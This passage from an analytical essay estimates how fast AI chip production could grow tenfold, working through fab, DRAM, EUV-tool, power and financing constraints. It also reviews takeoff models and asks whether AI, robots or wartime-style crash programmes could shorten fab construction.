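| DRAM wafers | 2.8 million | 1.3–2 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 370,000–500,000 | about 130,000 |

The N3-class requirement is 11 million wafers a year. That is more than five times TSMC's total N3 capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode, and about nine times what AI firms were getting. Newer nodes such as N2 also count as N3-class and could supply many of the wafers.

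AI would need 34 million DRAM wafers a year. World capacity is probably around 2 million a month, or 24 million a year, but the makers do not publish exact figures. Dividing the world's DRAM output by the memory per wafer that Patel's figures imply gives a lower estimate of about 1.3 million a month, probably because many existing lines use older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer. AI would need 1.4 times the world's current DRAM output on the higher estimate and about twice on the lower.

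Packaging capacity would have to grow only three- or fourfold, less than it did between 2023 and 2025, so it is unlikely to determine how soon production could increase tenfold. N5 production would need no new fabs, although TSMC could convert fewer of its N5 lines to N3.

The number of new fabs depends on what happens to other customers. In the table, an N3-class fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and a DRAM fab starts 100,000. Each costs $20 billion, though the DRAM figure is a guess. A DRAM fab processes more wafers for the same money because each wafer needs fewer steps.

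| | AI takes all existing capacity | Other buyers keep their share |
|---|---|---|
| New N3-class capacity, wafers per month | 750,000 | 820,000 |
| New N3-class fabs | 30 | 33 |
| New DRAM capacity, wafers per month | 830,000 | 2.3 million |
| New DRAM fabs | 8 | 23 |
| Total cost | $760 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Workers, if firms build them all in the same two years | 330,000 | 490,000 |

The left column is an extreme case in which the existing N3 lines make no new phone or PC chips and AI takes all the DRAM. The right column assumes that AI now uses about a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers. A realistic outcome is somewhere in between, with fewer and more expensive phones.

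Tools would make up about three-quarters of the cost, or $570–840 billion. That equals four to six years of the industry's spending on wafer-processing equipment at the 2026 rate. The new fabs would also need about 250 to 360 EUV machines if each machine exposed 120 wafers an hour. At 110 machines a year, ASML would take two to just over three years to make them, and could sell none to other customers during that time.

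Higher yields could reduce these numbers. If the yield of good dies rose from 60% to 75%, Nvidia would need a fifth fewer logic wafers for the same number of accelerators, and the number of new N3-class fabs in the left column would fall from 30 to 23. But engineers have to improve yields again for each new design and node.

### What could arrive when

The next table estimates how quickly fabs and EUV machines would each allow output to grow. Each year's estimate counts only EUV machines that ASML ships before that year starts, since installation takes months. The table assumes that the average machine exposes 85 wafers an hour in 2027 and five more each year after that, that ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028, and that AI gets 60% of all EUV passes.

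| Year | EUV machines | Gigawatts they allow | Gigawatts from existing and scheduled fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 340 | 70 | up to 38 |
| 2028 | 425 | 90 | about 55 |
| 2029 | 535 | 120 | about 70 |
| 2030 | 645 | 150 | depends on fabs approved from now on |
| 2031 | 755 | 190 | depends on fabs approved from now on |
| 2032 | 865 | 225 | depends on fabs approved from now on |

#### Within one year

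Cleanroom space sets the limit in 2027. AI firms should get about 2.1 million N3 wafers that year, enough for 38 gigawatts of accelerators, but wafers that TSMC starts after August won't become finished accelerators until 2028, so shipments of 30 to 35 gigawatts are more likely. Memory supply would allow a similar amount. The HBM for 15 million accelerators in 2026 would be enough for 43 gigawatts of Rubins, but many other accelerators use more memory per watt.

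Ordering a new fab can't change this. Even if higher yields and wafers diverted from other customers raised output by a quarter, it would still be around twice the 2026 level.

#### In two to three years

Output in 2028 and 2029 depends mainly on fabs already under construction. TSMC should have capacity for about 210,000 N3 wafers a month by mid-2027. If its second Arizona fab, second Kumamoto fab and newest Tainan fab each added 25,000 wafers a month by 2029, and AI firms took 86% of the total, they would have enough for about 53 gigawatts. Half of an assumed 150,000 N2 wafers a month would add another 16 gigawatts, if an N2 wafer supported as many gigawatts as an N3 wafer.

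These 70 gigawatts would be three and a half times the 2026 level. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, total computing power would be almost ten times as high:

3.5 × 1.4³ = 9.6

This is a few months behind the current trend, which reaches tenfold in mid-2029. Memory makers would have to supply about a million DRAM wafers a month to AI, perhaps twice as many as now. The projects that SK Hynix and Micron have announced could provide the difference if each project reached about 100,000 wafers a month, but the companies have not said how large the projects will be.

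Producing 70 gigawatts of AI hardware would use only about 35% of the EUV passes available in 2029. The rest would go to N2 phone chips, PC processors and memory for other devices. AI firms could outbid other buyers for some of that capacity, as they have on N3, but they would have to adapt their designs to the available nodes.

#### By the early 2030s

If AI's share rises to 60%, there will be enough EUV machines for 200 gigawatts near the end of 2031. If the share rises to 80%, there will be enough by mid-2030. If it stays at 35%, AI output will reach only about 130 gigawatts in 2032.

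In this timeline, the main limit on production shifts from cleanrooms to tools slightly later than in Patel's, because ASML now plans to make more machines than he assumed and TSMC's known fabs fill up slowly.

### If construction took half as long

Suppose chipmakers approved all the fabs needed for 200 gigawatts in January 2027. On the 39-month sample schedule, production would start in April 2030, and the fabs would reach full output in October 2031 after an 18-month ramp. Design and permits take nine of the 39 months. If builders halved the other 30, production would start in January 2029 and reach full output in July 2030.

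Building fabs faster would not make the EUV machines arrive any sooner. The table compares the dates, assuming AI's share of EUV passes is 60% or 80%.

| Construction time | AI's share of EUV passes | Fabs at full output | Enough EUV machines | 200 gigawatts possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | October 2031 | end of 2031 | end of 2031 |
| Half | 60% | July 2030 | end of 2031 | end of 2031 |
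| Normal | 80% | October 2031 | mid-2030 | October 2031 |
| Half | 80% | July 2030 | mid-2030 | July 2030 |

Halving the construction time alone does not bring the date forward, and a larger share of the machines alone brings it forward by only two or three months. Doing both brings it forward by almost a year and a half. These dates are for wafer capacity, so the finished accelerators would follow about four months later.

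Construction time matters more if firms decide later, which they almost certainly will. No chipmaker has proposed building close to 38 extra fabs at once. If the approvals came in January 2028, normal construction would delay full output until October 2032, well after the EUV machines were ready. Halving the construction time would allow full output by the end of 2031.

Faster construction would also help before output reaches tenfold. If TSMC approved ten extra fabs in January 2027 and they started production in January 2029 instead of April 2030, they could start about a million wafers during 2029, while still ramping up. That is enough for 18 gigawatts of AI hardware, which would add about a quarter to the 70 gigawatts expected from existing and scheduled fabs. The ten fabs would need about 65 EUV machines, a third of what ASML plans to make in 2027 and 2028.

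Faster construction brings no benefit if the supply of workers is the limit. Building a fab in half the time takes twice as many people on site unless they become more productive. A country with enough electricians and pipefitters to build ten fabs at a time at the normal pace could build only five at a time at double the pace, so it would finish the same number each year.

### Electricity and money

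The chips also need data centres with enough power to run them. If cooling and power losses take a fifth of a data centre's electricity, 200 gigawatts of AI chips need 250 gigawatts of supply, and the next year's chips need another 250 gigawatts. Dean put total US generating capacity at 1,280 gigawatts in 2025 and expected it to reach 1,350 by the end of 2027.

If production grew at a steady rate from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2031, firms would ship about 490 gigawatts of chips from 2027 through 2031. Running them all would take about 610 gigawatts, almost half of present American generating capacity. Data centre owners would switch off some older chips to make room, but most of the chips in use would be recent.

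#### The case that power runs out first

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably be the first constraint on the largest training runs, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. A year later, other Epoch AI research projected that if AI supercomputers kept growing at the same pace, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The researchers thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power.

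Both studies estimate how large a single training run or computer can become, not how many chips the world can use. A company that cannot get 9 gigawatts in one place can build several smaller sites. The Decoder reports that the 2024 study projected 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run at one site, but 2 to 45 gigawatts for a run spread over several regions. Running models for customers is even easier to spread across sites.

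Energy is also the limit in a self-described toy model from Stanford, built for teaching, because it assumes that power for AI grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. The energy assumption is hard to reconcile with the growth of OpenAI's data centres, whose capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Patel says some cloud companies have failed to deliver all the computing power they promised because their data centres were late. Getting a grid connection can also take longer than building most fabs.

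#### The case that chips run out first

Patel nevertheless expects chips to be the tighter limit, because the equipment for power plants and data centres is simpler and many more people know how to make and install it. Developers also have alternatives when grid power is scarce, while chipmakers have no such alternatives to an EUV machine. A developer that can't get a grid connection can generate power on site with gas turbines, and if the most efficient turbines have sold out, it can buy smaller ones that burn more fuel. The extra cost is small compared with that of the chips.

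Buyers' behaviour in 2026 supports the view that chips are a tighter constraint than power. Patel reports that Google is installing many Nvidia GPUs because it cannot get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres. AI firms are also signing binding contracts for memory years ahead, which would make little sense if they expected to lack the power to run the chips. Rising GPU rents are weaker evidence, because a power shortage would also raise them by leaving fewer working GPUs to rent.

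Chips therefore seem to be the main limit through 2027, but it is less clear whether they still would be in 2029. Seventy gigawatts of chips would need almost 90 gigawatts of power, and if 72% of them went to the United States, the country would have to add over 60 gigawatts in a single year. Dean expected American capacity to grow by about that much over almost three years.

At 200 gigawatts a year, power would be as big a problem as the fabs. Generating capacity can grow quickly. China added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, though most of it was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated power on average. But American rules keep the best AI chips out of China, so most of the new data centres would have to go where power supplies grow more slowly.

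#### Who would pay

At Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world economic output. Ten times that would be close to a tenth of current world output. The fabs would be a one-time cost of about $1 trillion, a small part of the total.

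Epoch AI found that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so better chips will not reduce this sum much, and ten times the gigawatts means about ten times the spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a little over four years, reaching that level in early 2031, slightly before the EUV machines were ready.

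Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle may not be able to keep increasing capital spending at their recent pace. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, new investors or much higher AI revenue. Epoch AI argues that spending could keep more than doubling each year from around $1 trillion only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

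If the revenue does not appear, money will limit production well before EUV machines do. Even then, the world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing. Steady production of 38 gigawatts a year from 2027 would add more chips each year than the world sold in 2026, and each generation of chips would do more work than the last.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, so its first two years can be compared with later estimates. The 2026 figures for computing power depend on growth continuing at its recent rate through December.

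| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Computing power made in 2026 | 25 million H100s | about 33 million |
| Total AI computing power, end of 2026 | 40 million H100s | about 53 million sold |
| Power to run AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 24–30 gigawatts |
| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |

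His figure for computing power in 2025 was close, but growth in 2026 has been faster than he expected. He assumed computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient silicon and 1.65 from more silicon. He underestimated electrical power by more, partly because he expected AI hardware to use only about 750 watts for each H100's worth of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate works out to about 1,500 watts.

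Dean correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would be the main limits at first. But he thought a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely before 2028, and N3 wafers became scarce in early 2026. He treated N5 and N3 as one pool and expected AI to use at most about 40% of it by 2027, even if TSMC added no capacity. AI seems to have reached that share in 2026. So many new accelerators moved to N3 at the same time that N3 ran short while N5 still had wafers for other customers.

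The 2024 Epoch AI study is harder to judge because its forecasts are for 2030. It forecast that the industry would be able to make the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI training by then, according to The Decoder. At current growth, the world's total stock will pass 100 million in 2027. Even if only a quarter were used for training, that quarter would reach 100 million in early 2029. The study seems to have underestimated chip production. Its prediction that power would be the first constraint has not held for production as a whole, but may still hold for the largest single training runs.

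Enverus's forecast of 25 gigawatts in 2030 is only slightly above the estimates for 2026. TSMC's plans for packaging and ASML's for EUV machines also exceed earlier forecasts. These forecasts were all too low, which is a reason to suspect that the calendar above is too slow as well.

Growth may also become harder, because much of the recent increase came from wafers and memory that firms diverted from phones and PCs, and AI chips already use most N3 capacity. Dean expected growth in AI chip production to fall from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times after 2027, once wafers became the limit. Starting from 38 gigawatts in 2027, production would then reach 93 gigawatts in 2031 and 200 gigawatts in 2034 or 2035. Reaching 200 gigawatts by the end of 2031 would require growth of about 50% a year.

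## Whether AI or emergency effort could shorten the timeline

The dates given so far assume that people keep building fabs and chipmaking machines much as they do now. AI could change that, and so could a government that treated chips as a wartime priority. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. If AI takes over the rest of the research, software could improve within months while the number of chips grows only as fast as fabs allow.

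Whether slow fabs would then hold AI back depends on how much software progress needs chips. AI companies use chips to train models, test ideas and run the AI systems that do the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a shortage of any of these inputs can become a bottleneck if they are strong complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for too little of another. For example, if half the time behind each advance is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, researchers who think ten times faster would finish less than twice as fast.

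80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* divides forecasters into two groups. One expects better algorithms to drive an explosion in AI abilities within 3 to 12 months. The other expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Fab construction would limit the speed of progress only in the second case. That case would also give governments more warning, because construction sites and tool orders are visible years ahead.

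Fabs are unlikely to hold back the largest training runs this decade. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that by 2030 chip production could support a training run using 100,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. At current growth rates, the largest run would use only 10,000 times as much. The largest companies can also take a bigger share of existing chips. A chip shortage would limit how many AI systems the world can run at once before it limited the largest training runs.

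### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. The last column of the table shows how far each could multiply computing power, or its equivalent in better software, before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
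|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, training methods and data | about three months to train a new model | 50% | a trillion times |
| Chip technology | does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt fabs and make the chips | 65% | a million times |
| Chip production | builds and runs fabs, using robots | years to build new fabs | 80% | 100,000 times |

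These numbers are very rough. The probabilities assume that AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The limit on chip production assumes that the energy comes from Earth.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of total research effort takes about 13% less time than the one before. At 0.8, each takes about 15% more time, and progress slows after an initial jump.

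Chip technology has a better record. Doubling spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, investment grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 (4.2 doublings), while the power of a chip grew a million-fold (20 doublings). 80,000 Hours describes this as a fivefold increase for each doubling of investment, but its figures support five doublings. Forethought expects a weaker return from AI, since AI would add only thinking and chips are closer to their physical limits.

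Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because it needs no discoveries. Doubling the number of robots and factories can about double how many more they build. Chip production also has the longest delay. Forethought expects AI to automate it last because it involves physical tasks across the whole supply chain and robotics has advanced slowly. The delay also varies within chip production, since fitting out a fab takes less time than building the machines that make parts for an EUV machine.

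Some hardware improvements require no new construction. For example, existing fabs can often make new Nvidia designs. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, finds that firms could probably bring new designs to mass production faster if they spent more than is currently economical. New ASML machines, by contrast, have to be built and installed before they can be used.

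The loops could combine in several ways. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate by themselves, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as industry expands. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking. The two scenarios differ partly in whether a very capable AI could build fabs much faster than people can.

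### How takeoff models treat hardware

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. He calls this period takeoff. His model tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

Effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

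Davidson assumes that once investors recognise AI's economic potential, global spending on computing will double about every three years. He bases this on chip industry revenue, the time needed to build a fab, and wartime growth in munitions production. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about ten years.

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which doubles it every 16 months. Davidson's assumption looks too slow for AI hardware so far, but the comparison is loose because his figure covers all computing, and AI chips have grown partly at the expense of phones and PCs.

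In Davidson's takeoff model, AI speeds up hardware research, but machines and equipment still limit it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold. The median takeoff in the model lasts about three years, and 80% of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. At the median, a fab approved when takeoff began would not reach full output until after takeoff ended.

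*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, represents the slowness of fabs as a cost. In the model, firms can expand computing power at a normal price over about two years, but pay a steep premium to go faster. The premium rises with roughly the fourth power of the pace, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling the pace multiplies the premium by about 16 instead of 4.

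GATE's two-year figure for the normal pace is close to the average construction time in VerWey's data, but it is optimistic because it is well below the three to five years that a fab needs from decision to full output. GATE also assumes that enough spending can eliminate any delay, which is doubtful for EUV machines in the short run.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to lead times. On current trends, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

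#### The industrial explosion

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the whole economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what machines and buildings each one owned. He calculates that an economy that reinvested everything it made could double its factories, power plants and robots roughly every year, with no new technology.

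*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats construction delays as money tied up in unfinished projects. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is even, each dollar is tied up for three months on average. The paper estimates that robots working around the clock could put up most structures in three to six months, with money tied up for an average of two to three months.

A fab keeps money waiting for longer. On the 39-month sample schedule, a dollar spent on the building waits about 20 months for production to start, and a dollar spent on tools about 7. If tools make up three-quarters of the cost:

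0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 7 = about 10 months

Even that leaves out the ramp and the time that toolmakers spend building the machines.

Readers of the technical version objected that chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the economy can compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry. He also said that he had not studied chipmaking in detail and that broad industry categories could hide such a bottleneck. This is a weakness for forecasts of AI hardware, because an economy with plenty of steel and robots would still be short of AI chips if a few hundred specialists polished all the mirrors for EUV machines.

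Binder's yearly doubling begins late because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. He expects the first doubling of total output to take several years after AI can do all cognitive work, and doubling electricity generation to take about four years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for better production methods, which shortens the eventual doubling time to four to eight months, but construction delays matter more at that pace.

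### Why advanced AI might help little

An AI that could do all office work ten times as fast as people, but had no robots, could design a fab in weeks, keep thousands of deliveries on schedule and analyse every defect as soon as a sensor detected it. Builders would still have to pour the concrete and wait about a month for it to reach full strength. ASML would still need four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, and installing it would take a few more.

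Raising the yield also takes experiments on real wafers. A change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and some defects appear only when a fab processes large numbers of wafers. A wafer spends months in production, so engineers may wait months to confirm a correction, however quickly they find it. Better simulation could replace some of these experiments, but engineers do not understand all the interactions between steps well enough to simulate a whole process.

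Robots may add little inside a finished fab, because machines already carry and process the wafers. People mostly maintain and repair those machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could damage a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so fabs would probably test robots for months before trusting them with this work.

If, for these reasons, AI sped up the growth of leading-edge capacity by only 20% to 30%, a growth rate of 14% a year would rise to 17% to 18%. After five years, capacity would be 2.2 to 2.3 times its starting level, compared with 1.9 times without AI.

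The physical limits are real, but the conclusion depends on a low starting point. N3 capacity grew by more than 40% in 2026, and ASML plans to raise its EUV output by 30% a year without new cleanrooms. Much of ASML's planned increase seems to come from better organisation and engineering, and an AI that did only office work could help with both.

Skilled labor is another possible limit. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that worker shortages make it unlikely that the world's AI chips will have performed more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. An H100 can perform about 3 × 10²² 16-bit operations in a year. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from the equivalent of 53 million H100s at the end of 2026, the chips could perform about 3 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, or only 0.3% of that ceiling. The result therefore rules out only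 an extreme acceleration, and the paper describes a significant expansion as plausible.

AI could also help train workers. Entry-level courses for technicians take about two months, and a full qualification about two years. However, CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* finds that fabs often lack people with job-specific skills, which formal education alone does not provide. Technicians learn much of the work on the actual tools, so a country with few fabs has few places to train them.

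### Why it might help a great deal

The quickest gains would come from fabs that already exist. If AI helped engineers raise the yield of large dies from 60% to 75% and start 10% more wafers on the same tools, output would rise by 38%:

75 ÷ 60 × 1.10 = 1.38

That is equivalent to adding about 79,000 wafers a month to N3 production of 210,000, as much as three medium-sized fabs would add. The gain could arrive within a year if memory and packaging kept up.

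Robots could relieve the shortage of construction workers. The 38 to 56 extra fabs needed for a tenfold increase would require 330,000 to 490,000 workers if firms built them all in the same two years. A robot working at human speed around the clock would work more than four times as many hours as a person, so 75,000 to 110,000 robots could supply the labour.

Factories could make that many robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work, let alone weld pipes for an ultrapure water system. Robots that became capable in 2029 or 2030 would also come too late for most of the fabs that could supply 200 gigawatts by 2031.

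Building in parallel can make up for slow construction. If firms finish ten fabs every year, the supply of chips grows by ten fabs' worth a year whether each one takes two years or four. A long lead time delays the first of them and forces firms to bet further ahead. For capacity additions to grow by 50% a year with a three-year lead time, firms have to start 3.4 times as many fabs as they are finishing:

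1.5³ = 3.4

With an 18-month lead time, they would have to start only 1.8 times as many. Faster construction therefore makes rapid growth less risky for the firms that finance it.

Greater willingness to pay could change those firms' decisions most. 80,000 Hours considers a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a person, which could earn $20 to $200 an hour. Even at $20, it would earn about $158,000 a year after running costs. A fab with 25,000 N3 wafer starts a month could supply about 160,000 accelerators a month, so opening it one month earlier would be worth:

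160,000 × $158,000 = $25 billion in the first year

That is more than the fab costs to build. The price of AI labour would fall as supply grew, so the real gain might be much smaller. But at anything close to these values, AI firms would pay for night shifts, spare tools and empty fab shells that look wasteful today, and they, rather than TSMC, would carry the risk of an idle fab. They would also outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers, but none of this spending would increase the supply of EUV mirrors in the first year.

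### Which stages could shrink

The effect on the whole schedule depends more on how much of it AI can speed up than on how fast the AI works. Suppose a fab takes 36 months, and AI does half of the work ten times faster:

18 + 18 ÷ 10 = 19.8 months

With a tenfold speedup from AI, about 20 months would remain. A hundredfold speedup would save less than two more months. If AI could speed up only a third of the work, 25 months would remain, and if it could speed up two-thirds, 14 would remain.

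The next table applies this idea to the sample schedule, in months. The shell and later stages overlap, so each row counts only the time its stage adds. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Stage | Mainly | Now | AI without robots | AI with capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | thinking and permission | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Shell | physical work | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Cleanroom | physical work | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
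| Tools and qualification | physical work and waiting | 10.5 | 8 | 6 |
| **Start of production** | | **39** | **30** | **19** |
| Ramp | waiting and thinking | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| **Full output** | | **57** | **42** | **28** |

Design is almost entirely thinking, so AI could shorten it a great deal. AI could write a permit application overnight, but officials would still have to review it and allow public comment. An air permit that takes 12 to 18 months would cancel out the time saved. Only a government can shorten permitting, by changing the rules or hiring more reviewers.

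Without robots, AI can speed up construction mainly through better coordination. The table's two-month saving for the shell matches the eight weeks that McKinsey says a central monitoring system saved on one fab. With robots, the shell would go up at about the pace of Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. This comparison is optimistic because fabs have thick floors and deep foundations.

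The estimate for tools assumes that they arrive on time. With capable robots, the building would be ready for its first tools about a year after the decision to build. But if EUV machines took 18 months to arrive, production would start about 25 months after the decision instead of 19, unless the chipmaker had ordered the machines before approving the fab.

Halving fab construction time would not help the industry as a whole if the EUV lithography machines arrived late, as the calendar for a tenfold increase showed. AI would also have to speed up work at Zeiss, ASML and their suppliers, much of which is slow polishing, coating and testing. Software upgrades for machines already in fabs look more promising because they need little physical work.

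### Crash programmes

People have sped up production before without advanced AI. Denain and Rivière compare annual output growth before and after a sudden surge in demand. They give growth as an annual multiplier, so 2 means output doubled in a year.

| Case | Before | After | Growth factor rose by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
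| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

One estimate is that a demand shock multiplies the annual growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones. AI hardware output, measured in gigawatts, grows about 1.8-fold a year. A shock of that size would raise this to between 2.5-fold and 4-fold a year, and output would grow tenfold in 20 to 30 months.

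Growth of 2.5 times a year is too fast to believe. Output would rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 50 in 2027 and 125 in 2028, but existing and scheduled fabs can support only about 38 in 2027 and 55 in 2028. AI hardware is also already in a demand shock, so the 1.8 figure probably includes part of the wartime effect.

#### Converting factories

American car makers could switch to making military vehicles and aircraft because they already had large buildings, metalworking machines and trained workers. Factories can still change products quickly. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière.

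Chipmakers have already done much of what a government might order in an emergency. TSMC has turned a display factory into a packaging plant, is converting N5 lines to N3, and gives AI firms the wafers that phone makers give up. No other industry has a stock of EUV machines that a government could requisition. If a government ordered TSMC to stop making phone and PC chips on N3 in 2027, AI firms would get only about 16% more N3 wafers, because they are already due to get 86% of them.

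Synthetic rubber is a closer match than tanks because the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry when it lost its supply of natural rubber. Building one took four years, even with wartime powers and government money. Unlike advanced chip fabs, rubber plants did not depend on a single foreign supplier for their most important machine.

#### Vaccines

Permission and financing can take much less time in an emergency, as they did for Covid vaccines. Governments paid for production before regulators had approved the vaccines, so factories could start early at the risk of throwing the doses away. In September 2020 the German company BioNTech agreed to buy an existing plant in Marburg from Novartis, and it began making vaccine there in February 2021. That month, Pfizer said it expected to cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to about 60.

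Chip buyers could copy the financial part of the vaccine effort by paying for fab shells and tools before they are sure of demand. Setting up the factories as quickly is harder. BioNTech took over a working site with trained staff and could buy most of its equipment from several suppliers, while a fab needs about 2,000 tools and a process with thousands of steps. A vaccine maker can also finish a batch in weeks, so it can learn from the results sooner than a chipmaker can.

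#### The fastest fabs

The best recent chip projects are a more useful guide. Adding Exyte's total for Taiwan to the time TSMC expects to need for tools at its second Arizona fab gives 28 to 31 months from the decision to build to the start of production. On the estimates above, an AI without robots would shorten the sample fab's timeline to 30 months, about what experienced crews could already achieve.

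An emergency programme could save close to a year on a fab in the United States by copying Taiwanese methods, if it could find the workers. It would save much less in Taiwan, where TSMC builds most of its fabs and crews already work through the night. These savings would also be hard to repeat at 40 sites at once, since the fastest projects rely on a limited number of experienced people.

### AI in fabs so far

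There are few public measurements of AI's effect on fabs. TSMC has not published how much its scheduling software adds, ASML does not separately report AI's contribution to its upgrade revenue, and the monitoring system that McKinsey described may not have used AI.

Current AI also cannot do much about the shortages of construction workers and equipment that TSMC complained about in 2026. Binder, who expects AI to transform industry eventually, wrote in August that AI agents were still clumsy at running a small shop and that he had failed to automate his own job.

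If AI begins to speed up chipmaking, the effect will probably appear first in the ramp, because analysing defects needs no robots or new permits. TSMC's third Arizona fab, which should receive its first tools in September 2027, will be an early test. A short ramp there would be weak evidence by itself, since the growing experience of TSMC's Arizona staff could also shorten it.
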